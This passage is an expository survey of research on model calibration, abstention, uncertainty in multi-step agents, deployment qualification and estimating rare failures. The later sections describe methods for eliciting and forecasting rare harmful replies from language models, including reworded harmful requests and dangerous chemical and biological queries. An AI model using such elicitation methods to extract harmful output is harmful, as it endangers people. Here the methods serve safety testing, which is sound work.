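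Developers can also reward good confidence estimates directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method by Damani and co-authors in which the model states a confidence *q* with each answer and receives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81.

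If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest, at *p*², when the model states *q* = *p*. So an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16. The model does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its probability accurately. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) mentions a proof that the same holds for a whole class of penalties.

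A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate probabilities, but it has no upper limit and can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. With natural logarithms, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score zero. The model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier penalty avoids this because the average score is *p*², which is never negative.

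These proofs describe the best possible response to the reward, but they do not guarantee that training will find it or that calibration learned on mathematics will carry over to medicine. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence that a model states while reasoning, with the aim of improving calibration while losing little accuracy.

A simpler reward gives partial credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.3, the model should abstain when its chance of being right is below 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards of this kind significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. Careful training beforehand on examples of abstention could also help models recognise when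 to abstain.

The portrait study did not examine how companies trained their models, so it is unclear how much such methods contributed to the improvement it found. GPT-5.6 Sol's training, whatever it involved, did not prevent the model from stating 98% confidence on the document questions.

### How far abstention falls short of the ideal

An abstaining system needs to decline the answers that are most likely to be wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks all its right answers above all its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. The ideal system can answer 80 cases without an error, but if it answers 90, ten must be wrong and its accuracy falls to 89% (80/90). A real system that answers 80 cases and gets 72 right has an accuracy of 90%, 10 points below the ideal.

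In Sánchez's data, when the folder included irrelevant documents, Claude Fable 5 gave 118 answers with a stated confidence, of which 95 were right. Withholding the answers with less than 90% confidence would have removed 14 of the 23 errors, along with 23 right answers. Of the remaining 81 answers, 89% were right, against an ideal of 100%. The same rule would have removed only four of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26 errors, because Sol was highly confident in almost all its answers.

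For Sol, running out of searches would have been a better signal for withholding answers than stated confidence. Sol used up its search allowance in 25 cases and had to answer with what it had found. Withholding those answers would have removed 14 wrong answers and 11 right ones. How a model reached its answer can therefore be more informative than the confidence it states.

For the conjectures, the 17 problems with the highest ratings included four that the model solved, a success rate of 24%. A random choice of 17 would have averaged 10%, and the ideal choice would have included all nine that the model solved, or 53%. Choosing by rating thus achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance.

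Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to five causes. Some outcomes cannot be predicted from the available information. The model may be too simple to learn the pattern, and its confidence scores may rank cases incorrectly. The developer may have too few test cases to set the threshold accurately. Training problems or distribution shift can also increase the shortfall. These causes overlap, since a better model often ranks cases better too, so they are more useful as a checklist than as an exact breakdown.

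They find that the usual methods of correcting calibration do little to close the gap. These methods rescale the scores but mostly leave their order unchanged, so a system that declines a fixed share of cases still declines the same ones. Rescaling still matters when the threshold is based on the costs of errors and reviews, because that rule depends on the actual probability. A hospital's system would then decline a more suitable number of cases, but not necessarily the right ones.

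Improving the ranking of cases requires new information about each one. In experiments on images and text, Rabanser and Papernot found that only corrections using richer features of the input meaningfully improved it. Much of the older research on abstention used image classifiers, and in their tests on such models, distribution shift added to the gap. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser's doctoral thesis (August 2025), describes a method that needs less compute than an ensemble. It compares the predictions a single model made at different stages of its training. Cases on which those predictions keep changing are better candidates for abstention.

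The thesis also shows that a dishonest operator can misuse abstention. A lender could train its model to give artificially low confidence scores for a chosen group of applicants, then turn them away on the grounds of caution while the model's overall accuracy stayed high. Rabanser's defence combines a calibration audit with a cryptographic proof that the lender uses the audited model. The audit can detect the manipulation because the model will be right about these applicants more often than its confidence scores imply, but the auditor needs known outcomes for people in the targeted group.

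## Tests of agents that act over many steps

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by planning, calling tools such as databases or search engines, and acting on what they return. The confidence scores in the previous section apply to a single answer, but someone who relies on an agent needs to know whether the whole run, from the request to the final result, will succeed.

### What changes when a model acts

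*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books flights. It asks for the customer's ID, looks up records, asks about dates or budget, and then makes the reservation. Each step relies on the earlier ones, so an agent that misreads a date may search for the wrong flights and then book one. Some of the uncertainty also comes from outside the model, because the customer may be vague or the database out of date.

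Some errors are also harder to undo than others. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. They reviewed 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, and found almost no work on agents from before 2024. They sort the sources of uncertainty by the response each one calls for, which a single confidence score cannot show. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user, and if it lacks knowledge, it should search or hand over to someone else. If a tool is unreliable, the agent can repeat the query or check another source. If an early mistake has spread, the agent should make a new plan, and if another agent makes a doubtful claim, it should weigh that claim against dissenting views.

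Oh and colleagues argue that an account of an agent's uncertainty should cover both individual turns and the whole run. If entropy is the measure, the parts add up exactly:

uncertainty of the run = uncertainty of the request + Σ (uncertainty of the agent's action + uncertainty of the reply)

The sum runs over all turns, and a reply can come from a tool or a user. Oh and colleagues want this total to be lower, on average, for runs that succeed than for runs that fail. But no term is negative, so an extra turn can never lower the total, even if the agent uses that turn to ask a question that makes success more likely. High entropy can also just mean that several actions would work equally well. Oh and colleagues list how uncertainty changes during an interaction as one of their unsolved challenges.

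In tests with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence predicted which runs would fail with AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.69. These existing measures averaged the uncertainty of the agent's own actions and left out the replies it received. The results therefore show that the measures are weak, but not whether a fuller account that includes those replies would do better.

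### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the run. If errors are independent, about 60% of runs succeed (0.99⁵⁰). But errors may not be independent. Suppose each step goes wrong once in 100 runs, for 50 errors in total. If all the errors fall in one run, the other 99 succeed, and if they fall in 50 different runs, only 50 succeed. An agent that states 99% confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated for each step in all these cases, yet its success rate over whole runs can be anywhere from 50% to 99%.

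For two steps with success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, Lin and colleagues give the exact relationship:

chance that both succeed = *p₁p₂* + ρ √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If each step succeeds half the time, multiplying the two rates gives a 25% chance that both succeed. The actual chance is 50% if the steps always succeed together (ρ = 1) and zero if one succeeds only when the other fails (ρ = −1).

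Conformal guarantees also weaken over many steps. If each of 50 steps has a 99% guarantee and nothing is known about how their errors are related, the guarantee for all 50 together is only 50%. The guarantee for each step is also harder to obtain, because an agent's steps depend on earlier ones and so are not exchangeable.

Multiplying the success probabilities of each step gives the correct probability that a whole run succeeds if each one is conditional on all earlier steps having succeeded. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate for late steps because few runs reach them without an error. If each step is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, only 12% of runs are still free of errors after 20 steps.

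Lin and colleagues measured how errors cluster in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has to complete chores. A planning program calculates the distance to the goal, and a step counts as right if it does not increase that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a predicted 49% of runs with no wrong step, but the observed figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the observed figure 27%. The predictions were too low because errors tended to fall in the same runs.

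When the product of an agent's stated confidences is too high, the more likely cause is overconfidence at each step. An agent that states 98% confidence but is right 90% of the time overstates its accuracy by 8 percentage points. Over 20 independent steps, its stated confidences multiply to 67%, but the true chance that every step is right is 12%. In a test with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the products of the stated confidences.

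These calculations assume that an agent cannot repair a wrong step, but many agents can retry a failed search or make a new plan. Researchers also have some choice in what they count as a wrong step. In ALFWorld, the correlation between a step succeeding and all earlier steps having succeeded ranged from 0.04 to 0.40 for the same model, depending on how strictly the researchers defined success.

### Calibration at checkpoints

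Evaluators can avoid labelling steps by comparing the agent's forecasts with the final result. At each step, or checkpoint, the agent states the chance that the whole run will succeed. Lin and colleagues then calculate the expected calibration error, as in the opening section, from the forecasts at all checkpoints.

They tried the measure on four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for articles, with at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did chores in ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps per run. Qwen3.5-9B had 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B had 416. As a baseline, they fitted a simple formula that predicts success from the step number alone.

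| Model and task | Runs that succeeded | AUROC: stated / step number | Calibration error: stated / step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.125 / 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.53 / 0.76 | 0.209 / 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.29 / 0.77 | 0.650 / 0.009 |

Stated confidence did not consistently beat the step number. In ALFWorld it was clearly worse on both measures, and Llama tended to be more confident in runs that failed. For Qwen2.5-32B, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini's stated confidence ranked its runs better than the step number did, but its calibration error was 0.248, more than 0.2 higher.

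The step number helps predict failure in ALFWorld because successful runs end early, while failing runs tend to continue to the limit. On the easiest type of chore, runs averaged 16 steps and 97% succeeded. On the hardest, they averaged 46 steps and 14% succeeded. However, the step number cannot show which of two runs at step 10 is more likely to fail. Stated confidence might, but the AUROCs do not test this separately because they pool forecasts from all points in a run.

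The calibration comparison also favours the baseline, because it learned from runs with known outcomes and the models received no such feedback. Correcting Llama's forecasts with the same kind of data reduced their calibration error to below 0.001, but it did so by changing nearly every forecast to about 11%. The AUROC was then 0.498, which is about chance. Like the model in the opening section that gives every patient a 38% chance of disease, the corrected forecasts were calibrated but useless for telling cases apart.

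The error also changes direction during a run, which the average over the whole run doesn't show. The table shows stated confidence minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 | +83 |

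All four models were more overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. Qwen2.5-32B's results suggest that this happened because the model hardly lowered its forecast as a run went on, even though needing six steps was a sign of trouble. Its average forecast was about 49% at the first step and 45% at the sixth, while the success rate fell from 66% for all runs to 13% for the 15 runs that reached the sixth step. A single correction fitted to all its forecasts reduced the overall calibration error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the direction of the error at each stage of a run.

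A model's confidence in its next step and its confidence in the whole run can be wrong in opposite directions, so developers need to check the two separately. Late in the ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B was 31 points underconfident about individual steps and 42 points overconfident about the whole run.

By the time an agent's failure is obvious, it may be too late to act. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Both models stated about 85% confidence in the wrong step. The agents got back to where they had been in about 60% of these runs, but at most 10% went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues conclude that undoing the damage used up the remaining steps. This comparison cannot rule out that harder chores caused both the errors and the failures.

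Deciding whether to intervene in a run requires an estimate of how much intervening would help, as well as an accurate forecast of failure. Suppose two runs each have a 30% chance of failure, failure causes a loss of 100 units, and asking the user a question adds a loss of 2. In one run, asking would reduce the chance of failure to 5%, so the expected loss would fall from 30 to 7. In the other, the agent has already sent the wrong email and asking would change nothing, so the expected loss would rise from 30 to 32. To estimate the benefit of intervening, researchers need to intervene in some runs but not others and compare the results. Lin and colleagues list this among ten open problems, along with the lack of a shared public collection of runs from different fields.

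The long runs in the experiments used models with only 8 or 9 billion parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only leading commercial model tested, averaged 2.7 steps per question. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the strongest agents behave on long tasks.

### Confidence stated before starting

A forecast of an agent's chance of success, made before the first step, could help a user decide whether to start the task or give it to a stronger agent. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested such forecasts on terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to configure software, repair code or process data. They showed each model only the task description, asked it five times for its chance of success, and averaged the answers. They then let it attempt each task up to 32 times, which gave a much better estimate of the true chance than a single attempt would.

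| Model | Actual success rate | Overconfidence, easier test | Overconfidence, harder test | Brier score, easier test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 15 points | 0.21 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 24 points | 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 41 points | 0.40 |

The success rates are for the easier test. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, while the other two models have 9 billion each. All three models' forecasts fell on the harder test, but by less than their success rates. On a task involving login tokens, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success, but Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times.

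GLM-5.2 had the best Brier score, 0.21, but it would have scored slightly better, about 0.20, by always stating its average success rate of 73%. The other two models would also have done better by always stating their own averages. A developer who has records of a model's past attempts should therefore check whether its forecasts are more accurate than its average success rate before using them to assign work.

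Models also had difficulty judging finished work. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the logs of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and had it score them to pick the one most likely to have succeeded. On the easier test, choosing at random would succeed 42% of the time and choosing perfectly would succeed 85% of the time. GLM-5.2's choices succeeded 65% of the time and the small models' choices 54–55%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had succeeded. An agent can therefore produce a right answer over repeated attempts but be unable to identify it.

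### Uncertainty passed between agents

In some systems, several agents divide up a task and send each other messages. An agent can then be confident in its own reasoning while relying on a colleague's mistake. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, estimate the risk that each message is wrong by combining the agent's own uncertainty with the risk it inherits:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *u*) × Π (1 − *αₚrₚ*)

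Here *u* is the chance that the agent makes its own error, *rₚ* is the risk that an incoming message *p* is wrong, and *αₚ* is how far the agent says it accepted it. The product covers all incoming messages. The agent's message is right only if the agent makes no error of its own and accepts none from others.

In one case, four painters each worked three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks. That is 9 hours a day for 21 days, or 189 hours per painter. Two of the three agents wrongly divided this by four, and a fourth agent summarised their answers.

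| Agent | Answer | Chance of error | Summariser's acceptance | Risk passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 47.25 hours (wrong) | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Science | 47.25 hours (wrong) | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Code | 189 hours (right) | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

The summariser chose 47.25 hours, with an estimated 10% chance that it had made an error itself. The formula gives 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985, or about 47%, which is a much better warning than 10%.

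Liu and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, medical questions and programming. They used several models, arranged four agents in three different ways, and estimated each agent's own uncertainty from either token probabilities or stated confidence. In the main results for final answers, the formula raised the AUROC in 52 of 54 comparisons. The median relative gain was about 7%. One of the largest gains was from 0.60 to 0.79 on medical questions, but 32 of the 54 scores were still below 0.7.

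When an incoming message was wrong, agents that reported the lowest acceptance of it repeated the error 5% of the time, compared with 97% for those that reported the highest. Yet ignoring these reports and assuming full acceptance of every message usually lowered the AUROC by less than 0.01. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from counting the uncertainty of earlier messages at all.

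The formula also assumes that errors in different messages are independent, which is doubtful when the agents are copies of one model. If two messages each have a 20% risk but are always wrong together, an agent that accepts both inherits a 20% risk, whereas the formula gives 36%. The formula has no separate term for rejecting good advice either. In the painters' case, the summariser's low acceptance of the only right answer reduced its estimated risk.

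### Qualifying an agent for deployment

Even with a confidence score, a developer has to decide whether an agent is good enough to use and how much human review it needs. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a procedure for this decision. The developer sets a target success rate for the agent and reviewers together, uses one set of cases to choose a rule for which results people will review, and then fixes that rule. The system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its success rate reaches the target on a fresh set of cases.

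The researchers tested this on 16 agents that audit patient records, for example to check whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They used 375 cases to choose the rule and 375 for the final test. Results with low stated confidence went to a reviewer, and the researchers assumed reviewers would get 90% of these right.

| Agent | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Estimated success with review | Lower bound |
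|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |

The target was 76%. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. GLM-5.2's estimate was just above the target, but the estimate's lower bound was not, so the model did not qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence values, and it could meet the requirement only by sending every case to a reviewer.

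These conclusions depend heavily on the reviewers' skill, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. Lowering the assumed skill from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review, across all agents and targets, from 53% to 76%. Review also took place only after the agent had finished, which would be too late to stop an irreversible action. To test a rule for intervening during a run, a developer has to run or simulate the agent under that rule, because each intervention changes what happens next.

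A success rate treats all failures as equally bad, so Chatrath and colleagues add an optional limit on CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases. Before seeing the final test results, the developer must fix how to measure losses, which worst fraction to use, and the highest acceptable CVaR, so that no one can relax the standard to let a favoured agent pass. The procedure then draws many random samples from the test cases, with replacement, and calculates the CVaR of each. The upper bound is a high percentile of these values, such as the 95th, and the agent qualifies only if this bound is within the limit. The audit study did not test this part of the proposal.

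Its weak point is the small number of cases in the tail, which means the verdict can depend almost entirely on whether one rare case happened to be in the test. The worst 1% of 375 cases is fewer than four. Suppose an agent causes a loss of 100 units in one run out of 1,000 and no loss otherwise. Its true CVaR over the worst 1% is 10, so it should fail if the tolerance is 5. But there is a 69% chance that 375 test cases contain no loss. Every random sample drawn from them then has a CVaR of zero, so the upper bound is zero and the agent passes. If a single loss does appear, the upper bound is about 80 and the agent fails.

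Chatrath and colleagues recognise that tail estimates can be weak, so they require developers to report how many cases the estimate rests on and to return a verdict of "insufficient evidence" if the bound is too imprecise. But they set no minimum number of cases, and a bound of exactly zero looks perfectly precise. A developer would need to fix both the minimum and the tolerance in advance.

A bound that allows for unseen losses gives a better idea of how many cases are needed. If the largest possible loss is 100, 375 cases without a loss show with 95% confidence only that losses occur in fewer than 0.8% of runs, so the CVaR could still be about 80. Lowering that bound to 5 would take about 6,000 different cases, all without a loss. Repeated runs of the same cases would not be enough, because they are not independent evidence about new cases. Few developers could afford such a test for long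 tasks that experts have to grade, so most would have to extrapolate from smaller losses or from other signs of danger.

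## Estimating failures too rare to see in testing

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails at rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so *n* trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For a million such trials, the limit is about 3 in a million, so ten billion uses of the system could still include about 30,000 failures.

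### The limit of plain testing

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software whose chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just meets this target runs for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, from the same year, similarly warns that people often require critical software to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate.

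Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of extrapolating from a program's improvement as its developers remove bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the developers removed the first bug and 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of these rates implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight target. Waiting for the 23rd bug to appear would take about 340,000 years.

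Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did similar arithmetic for self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States leads to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, by the same 3/*n* rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years, with about 96 deaths expected in that time, and a lower rate would take even longer to measure.

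One objection is that developers do not start from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a safety-engineering mailing list, points out that nobody builds a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in it beforehand. The useful calculation is how much test driving adds to that confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails once in a billion uses, and think that otherwise it fails once in a million. A million trials without a failure are almost certain in the first case and have a 37% chance in the second, so the engineers' confidence rises only from 90% to 96%. The message acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this reasoning.

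The 3/*n* limit can also be too low, because it assumes that the trials are independent, resemble actual use, and are graded correctly. If a million trials consist of 1,000 requests, each reworded 1,000 times, they may provide little more information than 1,000 independent trials, for which the limit is 3 in 1,000. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, adds that a failure rate depends on both the system and how it is used. Two people running the same program can face very different rates if only one often enters the inputs that trigger a fault.

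Developers also look for failures by choosing difficult or hostile inputs. This helps them fix faults but does not give a failure rate. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in that time.

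### Sampling from a version that fails more often

Importance sampling uses deliberately provoked failures and still recovers the rate in ordinary use. The tester draws outputs from an altered version of the system that fails more often, then gives each output a weight to correct for the alteration. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of output *x* under the real system and *q*(*x*) its probability under the altered one, the estimate from *k* outputs is

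failure rate ≈ (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

where *h* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives a certain bad reply once in 10,000 times, and the altered version gives it once in five. Of 500 replies from the altered version, about 100 will be bad. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or 1 in 10,000. Drawing 500 replies from the real model would have only a 5% chance of producing even one bad reply.

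The average of such estimates is correct as long as the altered version can produce every failure that the real system can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the model has another bad reply, which it also gives once in 10,000 times but the altered version gives only once in a million. A sample of 500 will almost certainly not contain it, so the tester will report half the true failure rate. In about one of every 2,000 such samples, the reply will appear with a weight of 100, and the estimate will jump to 20%.

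In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the method to harmful replies. They began with plain sampling, giving five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests from a standard test set. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful. The table compares each model's most likely reply to each request with 10,000 random replies.

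| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts toward Llama-3.1-8B's 74% even if only one reply in 10,000 was harmful, so the figure does not mean that the model usually complied. But someone who can ask as often as they like needs only one harmful reply. A test with a single attempt per request would have made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe.

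With so many attempts, even a low error rate in the classifier matters. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to have answered 63% of the requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms are much rarer. Even if all of that model's apparent failures were false alarms, the rate would be only about one in 50,000 replies. That rate could not explain the 74% for Llama unless the classifier made more mistakes on Llama's replies.

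Importance sampling gave estimates close to those from the 10,000 replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For harmful replies with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. The comparison is least informative for the rarest failures, since finding one harmful reply in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful replies. For some requests, they report estimates far below what plain sampling could check, including one of 5 in a trillion.

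They also found that a request's wording matters a great deal. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For a request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

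The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models. It also requires deliberately causing many severe failures, which may be dangerous if the system can act on the world.

### Searching for rare inputs

The rare event can also be the input, such as a question that a model nearly always gets wrong. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to create about 100,000 versions of each. The failures clustered heavily. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b came from versions containing the fraction 2/7.

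Their procedure draws a batch of versions, records which values appear in the failures, and draws the next batch with more of those values, reweighting as before. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for equally precise results. It also distinguished between models that would look equally good in ordinary tests. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

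But the search can only learn from failures it has already found, so if a batch contains none, the next batch comes from the same distribution. Kim, Gu and colleagues report results only for combinations of model and problem that produced enough failures to study.

Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose the event is a model's reply running past 10,000 words. If 10% of prompts produce more than 1,000 words, the tester keeps those and generates variations on them. If 10% of the variations exceed 3,000 words, and 10% of the variations on those exceed 10,000, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Six stages at 10% each would reach one in a million, with perhaps a few hundred runs per stage. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that statistical physics and computational chemistry already have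 many rare-event estimation methods that researchers can adapt.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated in stages how often models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. Their method needs only the replies, so they could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some estimates took as few as 200 runs. However, they used random numbers to generate the prompts as strings of tokens, so that the population of prompts would be precisely defined. They advise using the results to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates to expect in actual use.

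Working in stages also requires milder failures that lead towards the severe ones. Replies come in every length, so each stage can move on to longer ones. If a model fails only on one exact phrase, there are no milder failures for the earlier stages to use.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods on very small models, where they could check probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often found no trigger for the rarest events and estimated their probability as exactly zero. A staged search through the model's internal states largely avoided this problem.

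The best method depended on how the researchers scored errors. When underestimates and overestimates counted about equally, the staged search beat the strongest older method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted far more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer the older method.

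### Extrapolating from near misses

The methods described so far all produce the failure in some form, but extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, offers a way to estimate failures that no test has produced. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three general patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Hydrologists use this to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a much shorter record.

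To apply the idea to a language model, testers need a number that shows how close each test came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the probability *p* that a given prompt will elicit the bad behaviour, and convert it to a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with *p* and spreads out the very small probabilities. Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores follow the Gumbel pattern, one of the three. The fraction of prompts above a given score then shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that fraction plotted against the score is a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

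Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 tested prompts has a 1.1% chance of producing a bad reply, and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of the natural logarithm of rarity, or about 1.15 for each tenfold increase in rarity. These figures give the following forecast.

| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Chance of a bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.66 | 0.00006% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.51 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −0.35 | 24% |
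| 1 in 100,000 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 87% |

The test covers only the first two rows. If the tester had drawn one reply per prompt, every reply would probably have been harmless. Yet the line implies that one prompt in a million will produce a bad reply 87% of the time. This forecast depends on the slope, which comes from only ten points. If the score rose by 0.3 per unit, the forecast would be 57%.

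Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. For most tests, *p* was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than the probability of any harmful reply. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores, including the unremarkable ones.

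| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen risk | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row matters because many small risks can add up to a large one. If each of a million prompts has a 1 in 200,000 chance of a bad reply, at least one bad reply is almost certain, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

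Forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the share rose to 86%. The method made the more dangerous mistake, underestimating the risk, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. But its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5. In these cases the forecast and the true probability were both tiny, and the average absolute error across all forecasts was below 2 percentage points.

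In a smaller test that came closer to what a developer wants to know, Jones and colleagues sampled repeated replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and measured how often they contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's risk would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

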